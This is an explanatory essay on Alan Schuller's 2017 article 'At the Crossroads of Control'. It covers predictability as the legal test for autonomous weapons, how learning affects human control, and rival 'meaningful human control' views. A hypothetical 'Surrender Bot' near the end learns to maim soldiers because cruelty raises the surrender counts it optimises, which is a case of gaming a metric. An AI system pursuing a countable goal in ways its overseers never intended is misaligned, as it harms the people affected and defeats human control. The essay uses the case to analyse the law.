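# Alan L. Schuller's "At the Crossroads of Control" (2017) on autonomous weapons and the law of war

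## What is the article, and what legal debate did it enter?

*At the Crossroads of Control* is a law review article about how weapons that use artificial intelligence to select and attack targets fit with international humanitarian law (IHL). Under the usual definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can do this without further human action once somebody has activated it. IHL, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. Alan L. Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer, wrote the article, and the *Harvard National Security Journal* published it in 2017 (volume 8, from page 379).

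Schuller argues that humans may not give a weapon so much latitude that they can no longer reasonably predict whether its use will comply with international humanitarian law, because they would then have surrendered the decision to kill. He calls this surrender "functional delegation". He holds that the law does not require a human to approve each attack if compliance is reasonably predictable.

### The author and the project

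When he developed the argument, Schuller was a lieutenant colonel and a military professor at the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law, part of the US Naval War College. He was also a fellow of the Georgetown Center on National Security and the Law. In March 2016, he told an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Versoix, Switzerland, that the Stockton Center had begun a year-long project to connect international humanitarian law to the technology and military uses of autonomous weapons. His summary in the ICRC's report of the meeting, *Expert Meeting* (2016), says the aim was an objective study that researchers, policymakers and practitioners could use. The summary already contains most of the later thesis, including the sentence "Predictability is the key."

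Schuller described the finished project in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, an essay for the website Just Security. The team was made up of active-duty military and civilian professors, and the part of their work on machine learning left them unsure how to define a human decision to kill. A soldier carries out that decision most directly with a bayonet and at a distance with a cruise missile, but it is harder to say what a human has decided when a weapon learns and acts alone for weeks.

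The same research also produced a broader companion piece, Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Ford's *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), which covers the field from definitions to criminal liability. Ford, an Army lawyer who had also been a military professor at the Center, thanks Schuller among others and concludes that existing law is sufficient to ensure that most autonomous weapons operate lawfully. Schuller's article focuses more narrowly on how artificial intelligence, and above all learning, affects human control.

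### The rules a weapon has to meet

Under the principle of military necessity in international humanitarian law (IHL), a belligerent may attack what it must to defeat the enemy, unless another rule forbids the attack. The debate over autonomous weapons is about those other rules.

Distinction confines attacks to military targets, so commanders have to find out whether people are combatants or civilians and may direct attacks only at combatants. Proportionality requires that the expected incidental civilian deaths and damage to civilian property not be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Schuller's *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019) describes two extremes. Most military leaders would agree that killing one enemy foot soldier on the roof does not justify bombing an orphanage, and an army that called off every attack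 in which a single civilian might die would lose. People disagree about the cases in between. Until now they did not have to resolve that disagreement, because the law left the judgment to commanders and others rarely second-guessed it. A programmer who has to write down the threshold in advance cannot leave it unresolved.

The duty to take precautions in attack puts both rules into practice. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians and do what is feasible to that end, but neither term is exact. Shin-Shin Hua, a lawyer who discusses Schuller at length in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), found little that defines constant care. The best guidance on feasibility Hua could cite was from a 2000 report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, in which the duty was described as "high but not absolute". If the duty of care requires some minimum of human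 involvement in each attack, Schuller's thesis fails, and the text doesn't settle whether it does. IHL also prohibits inflicting unnecessary suffering on combatants.

The law of war also distinguishes a weapon that is unlawful in itself from a lawful weapon that someone uses unlawfully. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, who then chaired the Naval War College's international law department, illustrates the difference with a rifle and a biological weapon. A soldier who shoots a civilian has broken the law, but rifles remain lawful. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. A weapon can also be unlawful in itself because it is indiscriminate, and Schuller puts unpredictable weapons in this category. In the Just Security essay, he adds that this holds for any weapon, autonomous or not.

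Governments are supposed to identify such weapons before they reach the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In this weapons review, Schuller explains, the lawyer asks whether the weapon is illegal in itself and, if not, whether a commander could reasonably use it in accordance with the law of war. The United States never joined the Protocol, but Schuller treats customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, as a second basis for such reviews. A predictability test suits these reviews because the lawyer has to judge a weapon before anyone has used it in combat.

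### Loops, rules and learning

Most people in the debate sorted weapons by where the human stands. The standard terms appear in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that the advocacy group wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The Pentagon has its own labels for the same arrangements, which Schmitt matches up:

| Arrangement | What the human does | Pentagon term |
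|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Gives the command for each attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can override | Human-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Neither | Fully autonomous |

The armed drones of the time belonged in the top row because a person decided whether to fire. Schmitt's examples of supervised systems are the sea-based Aegis and the land-based Patriot, which the United States had operated for years against incoming missiles. The United States fielded no fully autonomous weapons in 2013.

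The categories are hard to separate in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, who says that operators of one American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells had about half a second to overrule it, and that few would want to. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to matter. Ford raises a similar doubt about Aegis, even when a human makes the final decision. Because the system has picked the targets and supplied all the data, the operator may be adding judgment or may just be pressing a button.

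Schuller thought this approach was misdirected. At Versoix he instead used the military's "OODA loop", in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. He asked which parts of that cycle humans had handed to a computer, and in what combination. When a machine hunts down one narrowly described target, a human has chosen that target beforehand, even if no human is watching the machine. He also called it futile to try to distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" weapons.

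Learning does make a difference. A traditional automatic system follows "if X, then Y" rules written by a programmer, so someone who knows the rules and the input can say what it will do. A learning system extracts statistical patterns from data and adjusts itself accordingly, so no one has to specify the solution. In reinforcement learning, the kind that interests Hua most, the system improves by trial and error in its operating environment. Hua's example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself and soon far surpassed human players. Nobody wrote its moves in advance, and people may struggle to explain such a system's choices afterwards.

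Autonomous weapons can be unpredictable for two reasons that are easily confused. The first is learning in the field, which Schuller calls in situ learning. A weapon that keeps changing after deployment may differ in combat from the version the lawyers reviewed. The second reason applies even to a system that has stopped learning, so forbidding in situ learning would remove only the first. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency explained at the same ICRC meeting that every autonomous system works within a model of its surroundings, which he called its design space, and that its response to anything outside that space is unpredictable by definition.

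### The argument from 2012 to 2017

Specialists had debated autonomous weapons for some time before Human Rights Watch brought the debate to a wider public in November 2012 by calling for a treaty banning their development, production and use. Its main legal claim was that these weapons could not obey the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. A soldier has to understand another person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and Human Rights Watch argued that a robot could not. It also argued that robots lack compassion, that leaders who risk no troops will go to war more readily, and that there may be nobody a court could fairly punish after an unlawful killing.

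Schmitt replied in 2013 in the online section of the same Harvard journal that would later publish Schuller. He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. He argued that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but that the lawfulness of each depends on its design and use. If the weapons could not meet the legal standards, he added, customary law already forbade them, even without a ban. He also considered a ban premature because no such weapon had moved beyond the design stage and some future design might protect civilians better than existing weapons. He and Jeffrey Thurnher then published a full-length article in the journal itself, *Out of the loop* (2013).

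Schmitt has the stronger argument about categories. The claim that every possible autonomous weapon must break the law is very hard to defend, and Human Rights Watch later became more cautious. Its 2012 summary had called the robots "incapable" of meeting the standards, but Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that they "would likely be unable to comply reliably". Schmitt's reassurance that existing law will sort good weapons from bad is weaker, because it depends on the weapons review. One participant at Versoix objected that states carry out these reviews on their own, with little transparency and with room to interpret the law as they like. Schmitt, Ford and Schuller also all worked at the Naval War College. Each wrote in a personal capacity, but their agreement that existing law is adequate is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection to one another.

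Schmitt had also assumed that autonomous weapons would attack only targets that met preset criteria, within an area set by humans, and he dismissed the idea of robots "taking on a life of their own" as a Hollywood invention. This description does not fit well with a weapon that changes its own behaviour after deployment. Hua observes that scholars had paid much less attention to machine learning than to the absence of a human, and names Schuller's article as one of the exceptions.

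Meanwhile a rival standard, "meaningful human control", was gaining support. The non-governmental organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the weapons-review provision, coined the phrase in a 2013 paper on British policy. The phrase has no agreed definition. On Hua's account, the broadest version requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information about the goal and the setting, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and someone who bears legal responsibility for the result. Some supporters regard it as a new principle of IHL, others as a guide to obeying existing ones. In a 2016 briefing paper for the UN talks, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed a demanding version, under which a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a fresh human legal judgment. They feared that people deciding from further up the chain of command would lose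 the ability to predict outcomes.

So advocates of human control already cared about predictability. Schuller disagrees with Roff and Moyes about whether ensuring it requires a human to be involved in each attack. US policy was less strict than either position. A Pentagon directive of November 2012, which Schmitt quotes, required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it didn't specify what levels were appropriate.

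Governments had agreed on little by the time Schuller published. By Ford's count, fourteen states had called for a pre-emptive ban, and three informal expert meetings had taken place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty framework for such questions. In 2016 the delegates could not agree whether to try to define "autonomous". Some participants at Versoix wanted better weapons reviews, and others wanted a new treaty. Another proposed working out how much human control existing law already requires, which is close to what Schuller tried to do.

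### The order of the article

Page references in later work, mainly Schuller's own 2019 article and Hua's, show how the argument runs:

| Pages | Matter |
|---|---|
| 388 | Machines follow their programming and do not decide anything in the human sense |
| 392 | The legal prohibition on weapons whose compliance humans cannot reasonably predict |
| 394–397 | The stages of a targeting decision, and what happens as machines take them over |
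| 401 | The "rational and objective standards" by which to judge a weapon's performance |
| 408–409 | The test of reasonableness |
| 409–413 | Sources of unpredictability, including the enormous data sets that a system would need to handle every eventuality |
| 415–425 | Guiding principles for keeping a weapon within the law |

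## Why does the article ask for predictability and not for a human in the loop?

Schuller and his critics agree that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful and that nobody may pass this task to a computer. They disagree about what a human has to do for that judgment to count. As Schuller restated it in 2019, and as he put it in the Just Security essay, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans must judge whether an attack is lawful.
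2. Machines follow their programming and do not decide anything in the human sense.
3. A killing in war must therefore trace back to a human decision.
4. It does so if humans could reasonably predict, when they sent the weapon out, whom or what it would attack.
5. So the law requires predictability. It does not require human input shortly before the weapon fires.

### Testing the premises

The treaty text supports the view that the duty falls on humans. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places some of its precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC adds, in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected issues* (2025), that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law operates only through what people decide and do. Neither point settles when a human must make the judgment. David Akerson, whom Hua quotes, argued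 that an autonomous weapon separates the force that owes the duty of care from its ability to exercise that duty. In Schuller's view, the force exercises it beforehand, when it designs, reviews and launches the weapon.

Schuller's claim that machines decide nothing is partly about language. The German research institute GIGA (2026) writes of machines making "life-or-death decisions". Schuller argues that an AI values its goals no more than a sewing machine values the clothes it sews. Its programmers may build value judgments into those goals, but the judgments remain theirs. The ICRC agrees with him that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

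This point supports Schuller's case less than it seems to, because even if the machine didn't make a decision, it doesn't follow that a human did. When the brakes fail on a parked lorry and it kills a pedestrian, nobody has decided to kill them. Schuller accepts this, since he uses "functional delegation" to mean that humans give up the decision without the machine taking it over. He also concedes that modern AI is less predictable than older systems and that its actions may be hard to explain afterwards, but he regards this as quite different from having the free will to redefine its goals. It is different, but a weapon can still pursue the goal its owners gave it in a way that none of them foresaw.

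The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that predictability preserves the link to a human decision. For Schuller, somebody must activate the weapon and be able to foresee what it will do. Foresight alone is not enough, because a forecaster who predicts a storm has not decided anything. In a passage from page 416 of the 2017 article, which he quotes in 2019, he asks how confidently humans can establish in advance that a weapon will kill "the intended people or classes of people". The words "or classes" are important because someone who launches a weapon against a class chooses a description, and the weapon attacks whatever fits it, whereas a soldier with a rifle chooses a particular person. If choosing the description counts as deciding, it matters little how long ago the human chose it, but predictability is not enough if the law requires a decision about the particular target.

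Schuller also describes what must be predicted in two ways. In the Just Security essay it is the death and destruction that the weapon will inflict, and in the 2019 article it is whether humans can use the weapon in accordance with international humanitarian law (IHL). One can be predictable without the other. A learning weapon might have a long test record in which almost every target was lawful, although nobody could foresee which targets it would pick. Its operators could then predict its compliance but not its victims. Predictable effects don't ensure compliance either, since, as *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) points out, the horror may come from a weapon that does exactly what its operators intended. Schuller needs a prediction of effects to show that a human decided, and a prediction of compliance to show that the decision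 was lawful.

### Why "reasonable"

Hua reports Schuller's reasons for choosing reasonable predictability from pages 408 and 409. Schuller rejects near-certainty as an "insurmountable goal" because software is complex and the fog of battle makes its behaviour even harder to foresee. A lower standard would encourage operators to blame violations on a malfunctioning computer. Military lawyers also already apply a reasonableness standard, and Schuller thinks states would refuse a stricter one.

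The last of these is a political forecast and is weak evidence of what the law is. The point about impossibility has better legal support. Hua cites a 1998 judgment in which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that the law cannot oblige anyone to do the impossible. The argument about blame is practical, and it partly works. If the law allowed weapons with an even chance of compliance, a commander whose weapon had destroyed a village could say that such machines sometimes go wrong. Under Schuller's test, the commander would first have to explain why anyone launched a weapon with such unpredictable effects. But any standard short of certainty leaves some failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and in those cases the operator will still blame the computer, with some justification.

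Eight years later the ICRC adopted similar wording, saying that users should be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". But it names weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms, as likely to fail that standard, whereas Schuller thinks some learning weapons could pass. The two may therefore disagree about whether a particular weapon is predictable enough, even though they use similar wording. Hua accepts reasonable predictability only as a minimum.

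### From the bayonet to the swarm

The examples in the Just Security essay put more and more distance between the person and the killing. They move from the bayonet to torpedoes, cruise missiles and air-to-air missiles fired over the horizon, which take longer and travel further, but nobody doubts that whoever fired them decided to kill. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that human control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to produce its effects and on what could change in the meantime. This fits Schuller's argument, because on this view time matters only because it brings uncertainty.

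An anti-tank mine can lie in place for a long time before anything sets it off, and the person who lays it does not know which vehicle will come, or when. Yet the law does not treat such mines as inherently indiscriminate. If IHL required human input close to the moment of every explosion, all anti-tank mines would be illegal. Schuller adds that a mine able to learn to recognise military targets better might be more lawful than an ordinary one.

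Mines are Schuller's best evidence that no general rule about timing exists, but they are poor evidence that the general rules protect civilians well enough. The ICRC, which regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, recounts how states kept adding to those rules. In 1907 they agreed that automatic submarine contact mines had to become harmless once the user lost control of them. In 1996 they adopted requirements for land mines that included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long the mines could operate. In 1997 most states went further and banned mines that a person sets off, though not those designed for vehicles.

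The submarine is the hardest example, and Schuller describes two versions. In the Just Security essay, it may attack hostile warships after days, weeks or months without human contact, and it learns to identify targets more accurately as it goes. His 2019 article describes more fully a vessel that hunts enemy submarines. It compares intercepted signals, sounds and underwater movements, rules out sea life and friendly forces, and calculates the certainty, as a percentage, that it has found an enemy. It attacks if the figure exceeds a cutoff that humans set. Fixed rules could still stop it, for instance if the enemy submarine is in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel.

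Schuller gives several reasons not to keep a person on board an underwater vessel, or in contact with it, to override mistakes. People make noise, need air and fresh supplies, and cannot survive at the depths a machine could reach. A vessel that does not need to communicate is also quieter, and there are few civilians at that depth for it to hit by mistake.

This works well for the 2019 submarine, which Schuller does not describe as learning at sea. If the system keeps changing, the cutoff may stay the same while the evidence behind it shifts. A cutoff for each attack is also a poor measure of the risk over a whole patrol. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one attack in twenty is a mistake and that mistakes are independent. Over twenty attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A lawyer judging whether the weapon is reasonably predictable has to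 decide whether to assess a single attack or the whole patrol, and has to consider whether the likely mistake is attacking a whale or a ferry.

The essay's swarm example is about speed. It refers to reports that China was developing unmanned systems to overwhelm an American aircraft carrier group. If a human has to approve fire against each incoming craft, the defenders may lose before they finish. This is a good reason not to want a rule requiring human approval, but it doesn't show that the law has no such rule. The example also doesn't show that the defenders need an unsupervised weapon, since operators can already override fast defensive systems such as Aegis.

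### Human judgment on each attack

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, would reject the submarine if it moved from one attack to the next on its own. They value predictability but regard it as only one element of meaningful human control. Technical qualities alone cannot guarantee control, because what a weapon will do depends on where and when someone uses it.

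Roff and Moyes base their legal argument on Article 57, which places duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. They read "attack" as a tactical event, below the level of a campaign or an operation, and infer that the drafters meant humans to use their judgment in each attack. On this reading, an admiral's general order to sink enemy warships would not be enough.

The inference is plausible but not compelling. The drafters wrote in the 1970s for armies of human beings, so the wording may reflect what they assumed rather than what they meant to require. Schuller's reply in the Just Security essay is no stronger, since he only asserts that IHL contains no such requirement. Roff and Moyes also admit that the law does not define an individual attack in practical terms. One attack can involve several uses of force against several targets, and nobody has settled how far apart these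 may be or how long the attack may last. A commander could perhaps approve the defence of the carrier as a single attack, which would weaken the swarm example considerably.

Roff and Moyes have a better argument against stretching the word "attack". If a patrol of several months counts as one attack, the commander knows less and less about the circumstances of each strike, until prediction is barely possible. Schuller should worry about this too, because he relies on predictability. Roff and Moyes also deny that a person who presses a button on a computer's advice, without understanding the situation, is in control. But if approval has to be informed, the person giving it must be able to predict what the weapon will do, so their rule needs predictability as much as his does. Hua, drawing on Andreas Matthias, adds that a person cannot meaningfully supervise a machine that has better information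 or works too fast to follow.

The ICRC's 2025 position is closer to Schuller's on timing than its language suggests. It insists that IHL requires humans to make context-specific assessments. Because no human, by definition, picks the targets after activation, the ICRC concludes that the assessment must come before activation. It treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but considers each attack to begin at activation. No human has to give a new order before each strike, but whoever activates the weapon must ensure that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

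The ICRC and Schuller disagree about how much a person can know at that point. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a lawful target only while they are using it, and a fighter may surrender within seconds. The ICRC doubts that a general description of a target can account for such changes. It therefore wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Schuller's submarine meets that restriction on targets, but its learning and its long time out of contact would still count against it.

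### When circumstances change after launch

Proportionality is especially hard to judge in advance because both the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage can change while the weapon is active. A bus may stop beside the target, or the target may lose its value. In an ICRC example, loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger assault on an enemy's air defences, so the attacker may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole assault. If the defences collapse on the first day, destroying another radar on the third gains little, and civilian harm that was acceptable at launch may by then be excessive.

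Article 57 also obliges attackers to call off or suspend an attack, as far as feasible, once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC infers that instructions issued in advance cannot be enough on their own. A weapon that is out of contact creates a loophole, because its commander receives no information that could make the excessive harm apparent.

Schuller's best reply would be that proportionality has always depended on the harm an attacker expects. A missile crew does not break the law because of something unforeseeable that happens after launch. A longer mission makes the harm harder to forecast, but his test can account for this. If planners cannot predict who will be near the target next week, the weapon fails the test for next week, and they have to shorten the mission, reduce the area or keep a communications link. The ICRC reasons similarly when it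 says that an assessment before activation is possible only under strict constraints.

This is convincing for the submarine, which may be away for months but meets few civilians, and for the defence against the swarm, which is over too quickly for much to change. It is far less convincing for a weapon that spends days over a city. On the duty to cancel, Schuller would have to argue that contact with the submarine is not feasible because it must stay silent to survive. The ICRC would limit that argument. An attacker cannot skip a precaution merely because the chosen weapon rules it out, and may have to use a different weapon that allows it. A navy would need to show that a submarine that stayed in contact could not feasibly have done the job.

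### Who decided, who answers and who is guilty

For Schuller, the use of a weapon is lawful only if a human has decided to kill. Whether a state is responsible for a violation and whether a person is guilty of a crime are separate questions. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) lists state responsibility and international criminal law as distinct regimes, along with product liability and corporate criminal liability.

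Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, so a state's responsibility does not depend on finding an individual who chose the victim. But there must still have been a breach, and unpredictability can make that hard to establish. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists unpredictability among the obstacles to determining international responsibility. Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, so a state could argue that a freak malfunction broke no rule. Schuller's test leaves less room for this argument, because using an unpredictable weapon would itself be a breach.

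Criminal guilt also requires a mental element. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the general standard short of intent is knowledge, which for a consequence means awareness that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will hit civilians is at serious risk of conviction, and the weapon's predictability helps the prosecutor prove that knowledge. But Hua points out that if a weapon passes every review and then fails in a way that nobody foresaw, no one could be held responsible, even though the weapon had met all the requirements of IHL.

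A commander who takes a chance on a plainly unpredictable weapon is harder to prosecute. The launch fails Schuller's test and is unlawful, but the commander may not have known that civilians would die. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Roff and Moyes therefore go too far when they write that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in hostilities, though the Rome Statute's general standard is stricter than the tribunal's.

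Command responsibility doesn't easily fill the gap either. That doctrine makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control. If machines decide nothing, as Schuller maintains, a weapon cannot commit a crime for its commander to prevent or punish. Roff and Moyes also want the law to treat these weapons as tools. They suggest that states could draw on strict liability, recklessness or dereliction of duty to refine commanders' duties if existing rules prove insufficient.

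## What limits does the article place on autonomous weapons?

Schuller's test allows a navy to send out a weapon that kills weeks later while nobody is watching. Any limits therefore have to come from what people build into the weapon and where they send it. Hua reduces his guidance to one prohibition and four principles, and considers them too general to help developers much.

### One prohibition and four principles

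"At the Crossroads of Control" treats functional delegation as unlawful. People breach this prohibition by what they do before an attack, whatever its outcome. A navy that launches a submarine whose targets it cannot foresee has acted unlawfully even if the submarine sinks only enemy warships. If a thoroughly tested weapon hits a ferry because of an unforeseeable fault, there has been no functional delegation.

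Programming alone can be a lawful form of control, so a weapon may operate without a radio link or an operator if its instructions are enough to keep its attacks within the law. But if the software revises itself in combat, its makers control the weapon only to the extent that they can predict what the revised version will do.

Schuller also does not require a human to approve an attack shortly before it happens. Hua infers from this that Schuller would accept a weapon that nobody could override, as long as its compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL) was reasonably predictable.

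Humans need to predict only the behaviour that matters to IHL. An autonomous submarine may choose its depth and search pattern unpredictably, as long as humans can foresee what it will attack. The behaviour that matters can change during a mission. The submarine's route is normally only a navigational matter, but it becomes legally important if it leads into a busy shipping lane, where a mistaken attack could kill civilians.

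Designers can also limit a weapon's destructive potential. They might give it hardware limits, such as a small warhead and a short battery life, or program it to shut down outside a fixed area. Such limits make the harm easier to predict, but they cannot make a random choice of target lawful. If a machine fired one bullet a day at a randomly chosen passer-by, the damage would be small and very predictable, but every shot would still break the rule of distinction.

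### Authorities and capabilities

Schuller divides what humans give a weapon into capabilities and authorities. Capabilities are physical, such as the vehicle, its ability to loiter, its sensors and its munitions. Authorities are what the weapon's software permits it to do, from following fixed rules to running a deep neural network, a many-layered learning program that may keep learning after deployment. In his 2019 article, Schuller writes that the legal question depends on "exactly what combinations are provided", not on how much of either the weapon has.

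A weapon's capabilities largely determine which situations it will meet, and the authorities it is given determine how it may respond. Suppose engineers put the same learning program into an anti-tank mine and an armed aircraft that can circle a city for days. The mine stays where soldiers buried it and can only explode or not explode. The aircraft will fly over schools, ambulances and crowds, and it has many ways to respond to each. A reviewer might reasonably approve the program in the mine and reject it in the aircraft. The reviewer might approve the aircraft if it used a fixed program that attacked only one type of military radar, away from civilians.

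Counting a weapon's powers would be a poor substitute for this analysis, because some additions make a weapon safer. A better sensor adds a capability and permission to abandon an attack adds an authority, yet both could help spare civilians. Leaving a weapon's software unchanged also doesn't guarantee that the weapon remains lawful. If a new battery lets a vehicle patrol for ten days instead of ten hours, it may encounter people and objects that its testers never considered. On Schuller's approach, the lawyers would have to review it again.

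### Which parts of the decision humans hand over

The 2017 article applies in detail the observe, orient, decide, act cycle that Schuller had used at Versoix, and Hua follows it closely:

| Stage | What the machine does | Effect on the link to a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watches military operations and detects possible targets | Little, since machines have long done this |
| Orient | Weighs intelligence, sensor data and battlefield reports, and identifies possible courses of action | Weakens it, because a commander's experience usually guides this step |
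| Decide | Chooses the course of action | Weakens it, because this is the last deliberation before the use of force |
| Act | Delivers the force | Little, if a human has already chosen the target, the weapon and the timing |

A cruise missile automates the last stage of an attack, but people have already chosen its target. The link between human decisions and the attack weakens when the machine makes discretionary judgments that involve values, because no human may have considered the question it is deciding. An example is whether destroying a particular bridge is worth the risk to the people living beside it.

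The stages are less separate in practice than in the table. Hua describes deep-learning systems that recognised targets but, at the time, only advised human operators. When such a system labels a shape as a tank, it both observes the shape and begins to interpret it. If the operator trusts the label, the machine has done part of the orienting, even though the operator formally makes the decision.

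Schuller allows humans to hand over the middle stages, orienting and deciding. The submarine in his example carries out the whole cycle by itself, but it has little discretion because its makers have reduced those stages to checking whether a contact is an enemy submarine and whether any fixed rule prevents an attack. If they had left it to choose how to weaken the enemy's fleet, it would have to compare targets, risks and consequences, and the human who launched it would have decided much less.

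### Why learning in the field is the hard case

Engineers normally train a machine-learning system, stop the training and then test the result. If they deploy the version they tested, the tests are evidence about the deployed weapon. Hua describes reinforcement learning as merging training and use, so lawyers have to predict both what the tested version will do and how it will change.

More testing beforehand can only partly solve this. Hua notes that even in fairly stable surroundings, the data sets needed to cover every eventuality could be "impossibly" large, so a weapon will meet situations that its training did not cover. This is a good reason to let it learn in the field, but it also makes the outcome of that learning hard to foresee, because nobody knows which unfamiliar situations it will learn from.

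What the weapon learns also depends on the feedback it gets. A submarine that fires a torpedo and detects an explosion may not be able to determine whether it has sunk an enemy or a neutral vessel. If it records every explosion as a success, its confidence in mistaken decisions will grow. An enemy could exploit this with decoys. The humans supervising the weapon may get no warning. Hua points out that a supervisor can spot problems more easily in a system with simple rules than in a deep-learning system, whose reasoning even its engineers may not understand.

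Schuller does not treat all learning in the field as functional delegation. His example is a mine that learns to recognise military targets better. Learning is one of the authorities a weapon can have, and the weapon's makers can restrict it. They might let a submarine refine its record of how a known class of enemy submarine sounds, but forbid it to add new kinds of target or lower the certainty it needs before attacking. They would still have to show that the refinements will make the submarine more accurate. Test results from one version could not establish that, so they would need to test the learning process itself many times under different conditions.

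Mission-type orders, which tell a subordinate what to achieve but not how, are a much harder case. In the Just Security essay, Schuller asks computer scientists to help lawyers understand how a learning weapon might carry out such orders and in what ways it might be unpredictable. He also wants research into technical methods of limiting a weapon's authorities and capabilities. When he published the principle that engineers can limit a weapon, it therefore still depended partly on future research.

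### Goals that a machine can count

In the 2019 article, Schuller adds that reviewers should judge a weapon by its effects and hold it to an objective standard, set somewhere between human performance and perfection. For the foreseeable future, he says, AI will need such standards expressed as numerical goals. An example is "Do not kill more than five civilians", although this is useless if the weapon cannot recognise a civilian. Programmers can only replace a goal like "Do the right thing" with something countable that they hope comes close.

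Schuller's civilian example is YouTube. The company can easily count clicks, so it can build a search engine that keeps people clicking. Building one that shows people what they should see would be much harder. If YouTube tried to steer users away from racist videos, it could count how many people still searched for them, but fewer searches would not prove that racism had declined.

Schuller's claim about numerical goals, which he based on a January 2018 interview with machine-learning experts at OpenAI, is now partly out of date. People routinely give language models instructions in ordinary words, including vague ones. His legal point still holds, because the ability to give a model the instruction "avoid unnecessary suffering" is not evidence that the model will follow it. The reviewer still has to decide what counts as following the instruction and measure how often the model does so.

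### The submarine hunter and Surrender Bot

Schuller considers the submarine in the 2019 article, with its human-set cutoff for attacking, a promising design because it has to settle a factual question, whether a contact is an enemy submarine. Whether someone in a city is a fighter or a civilian is also a factual question, but it is harder to settle because the surroundings are cluttered, human behaviour is ambiguous and the enemy may be hiding among civilians. He did not think the technology of the time could make that distinction alone.

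Real autonomous weapons have mostly had tasks closer to the submarine's. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC also warns that users are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target.

Schuller contrasts the submarine with a robot that he calls Surrender Bot. It enters enemy-held buildings ahead of the troops, carrying a laser that can cut through body armour. Its owners want to win with as few enemy deaths as possible, so they train it in a laboratory to find the best way to make soldiers surrender. It continues to learn in battle. It kills some soldiers instantly and cuts the legs off others. Sometimes it injures a soldier on purpose so that the screaming will persuade those nearby to give up. Fixed rules stop it from attacking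 anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded.

Schuller assumes for the sake of argument that the robot can identify enemy fighters, and he leaves open whether it is inherently unlawful. He focuses on the prohibition on unnecessary suffering, which people themselves apply inconsistently. A soldier who twists a bayonet after stabbing an enemy may be causing needless pain or making sure of a lawful kill. Artillery crews may mix white phosphorus with high explosive because the combination burns fuel depots efficiently, but it also causes terrible burns. Schuller thinks this rule would be even harder to quantify than proportionality, because there is no established benchmark for weighing an enemy's suffering.

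Surrender Bot also shows that a countable goal is not enough. Surrenders and enemy deaths are easy to count, but nobody has found a way to count the suffering that the law forbids. The robot becomes cruel because cruelty improves the numbers it can count. Because a machine has no sense of decency to restrain it, its designers would have to think of each cruelty and prohibit it separately. A 1995 treaty protocol already prohibits laser weapons designed to blind, but the robot might learn to slice small pieces off its victims. It might also learn the ideal method, which is to shoot the weapons out of their hands.

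The example exposes a gap in Schuller's test if planners have to predict only which people or classes of people a weapon will kill. Surrender Bot's operators can predict that its victims will be enemy fighters inside a particular building, but not which fighters it will attack or what it will do to them. A reviewer who checked only the class of victims could approve the robot, so the prediction must also cover the manner of attack.

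### The military cost of tight limits

One solution would be to limit Surrender Bot to killing instantly or waiting. This would largely avoid the problem of judging suffering, but Schuller objects that the robot would then be little more useful than older weapons and less likely to survive. It would probably kill more soldiers than necessary, since it could no longer frighten them into surrendering. He concedes more generally that if militaries use AI only where they can easily quantify everything relevant, they may limit it so much "as to negate their military advantage". He therefore calls it tempting but unsatisfying to keep AI out of settings that are hard to quantify.

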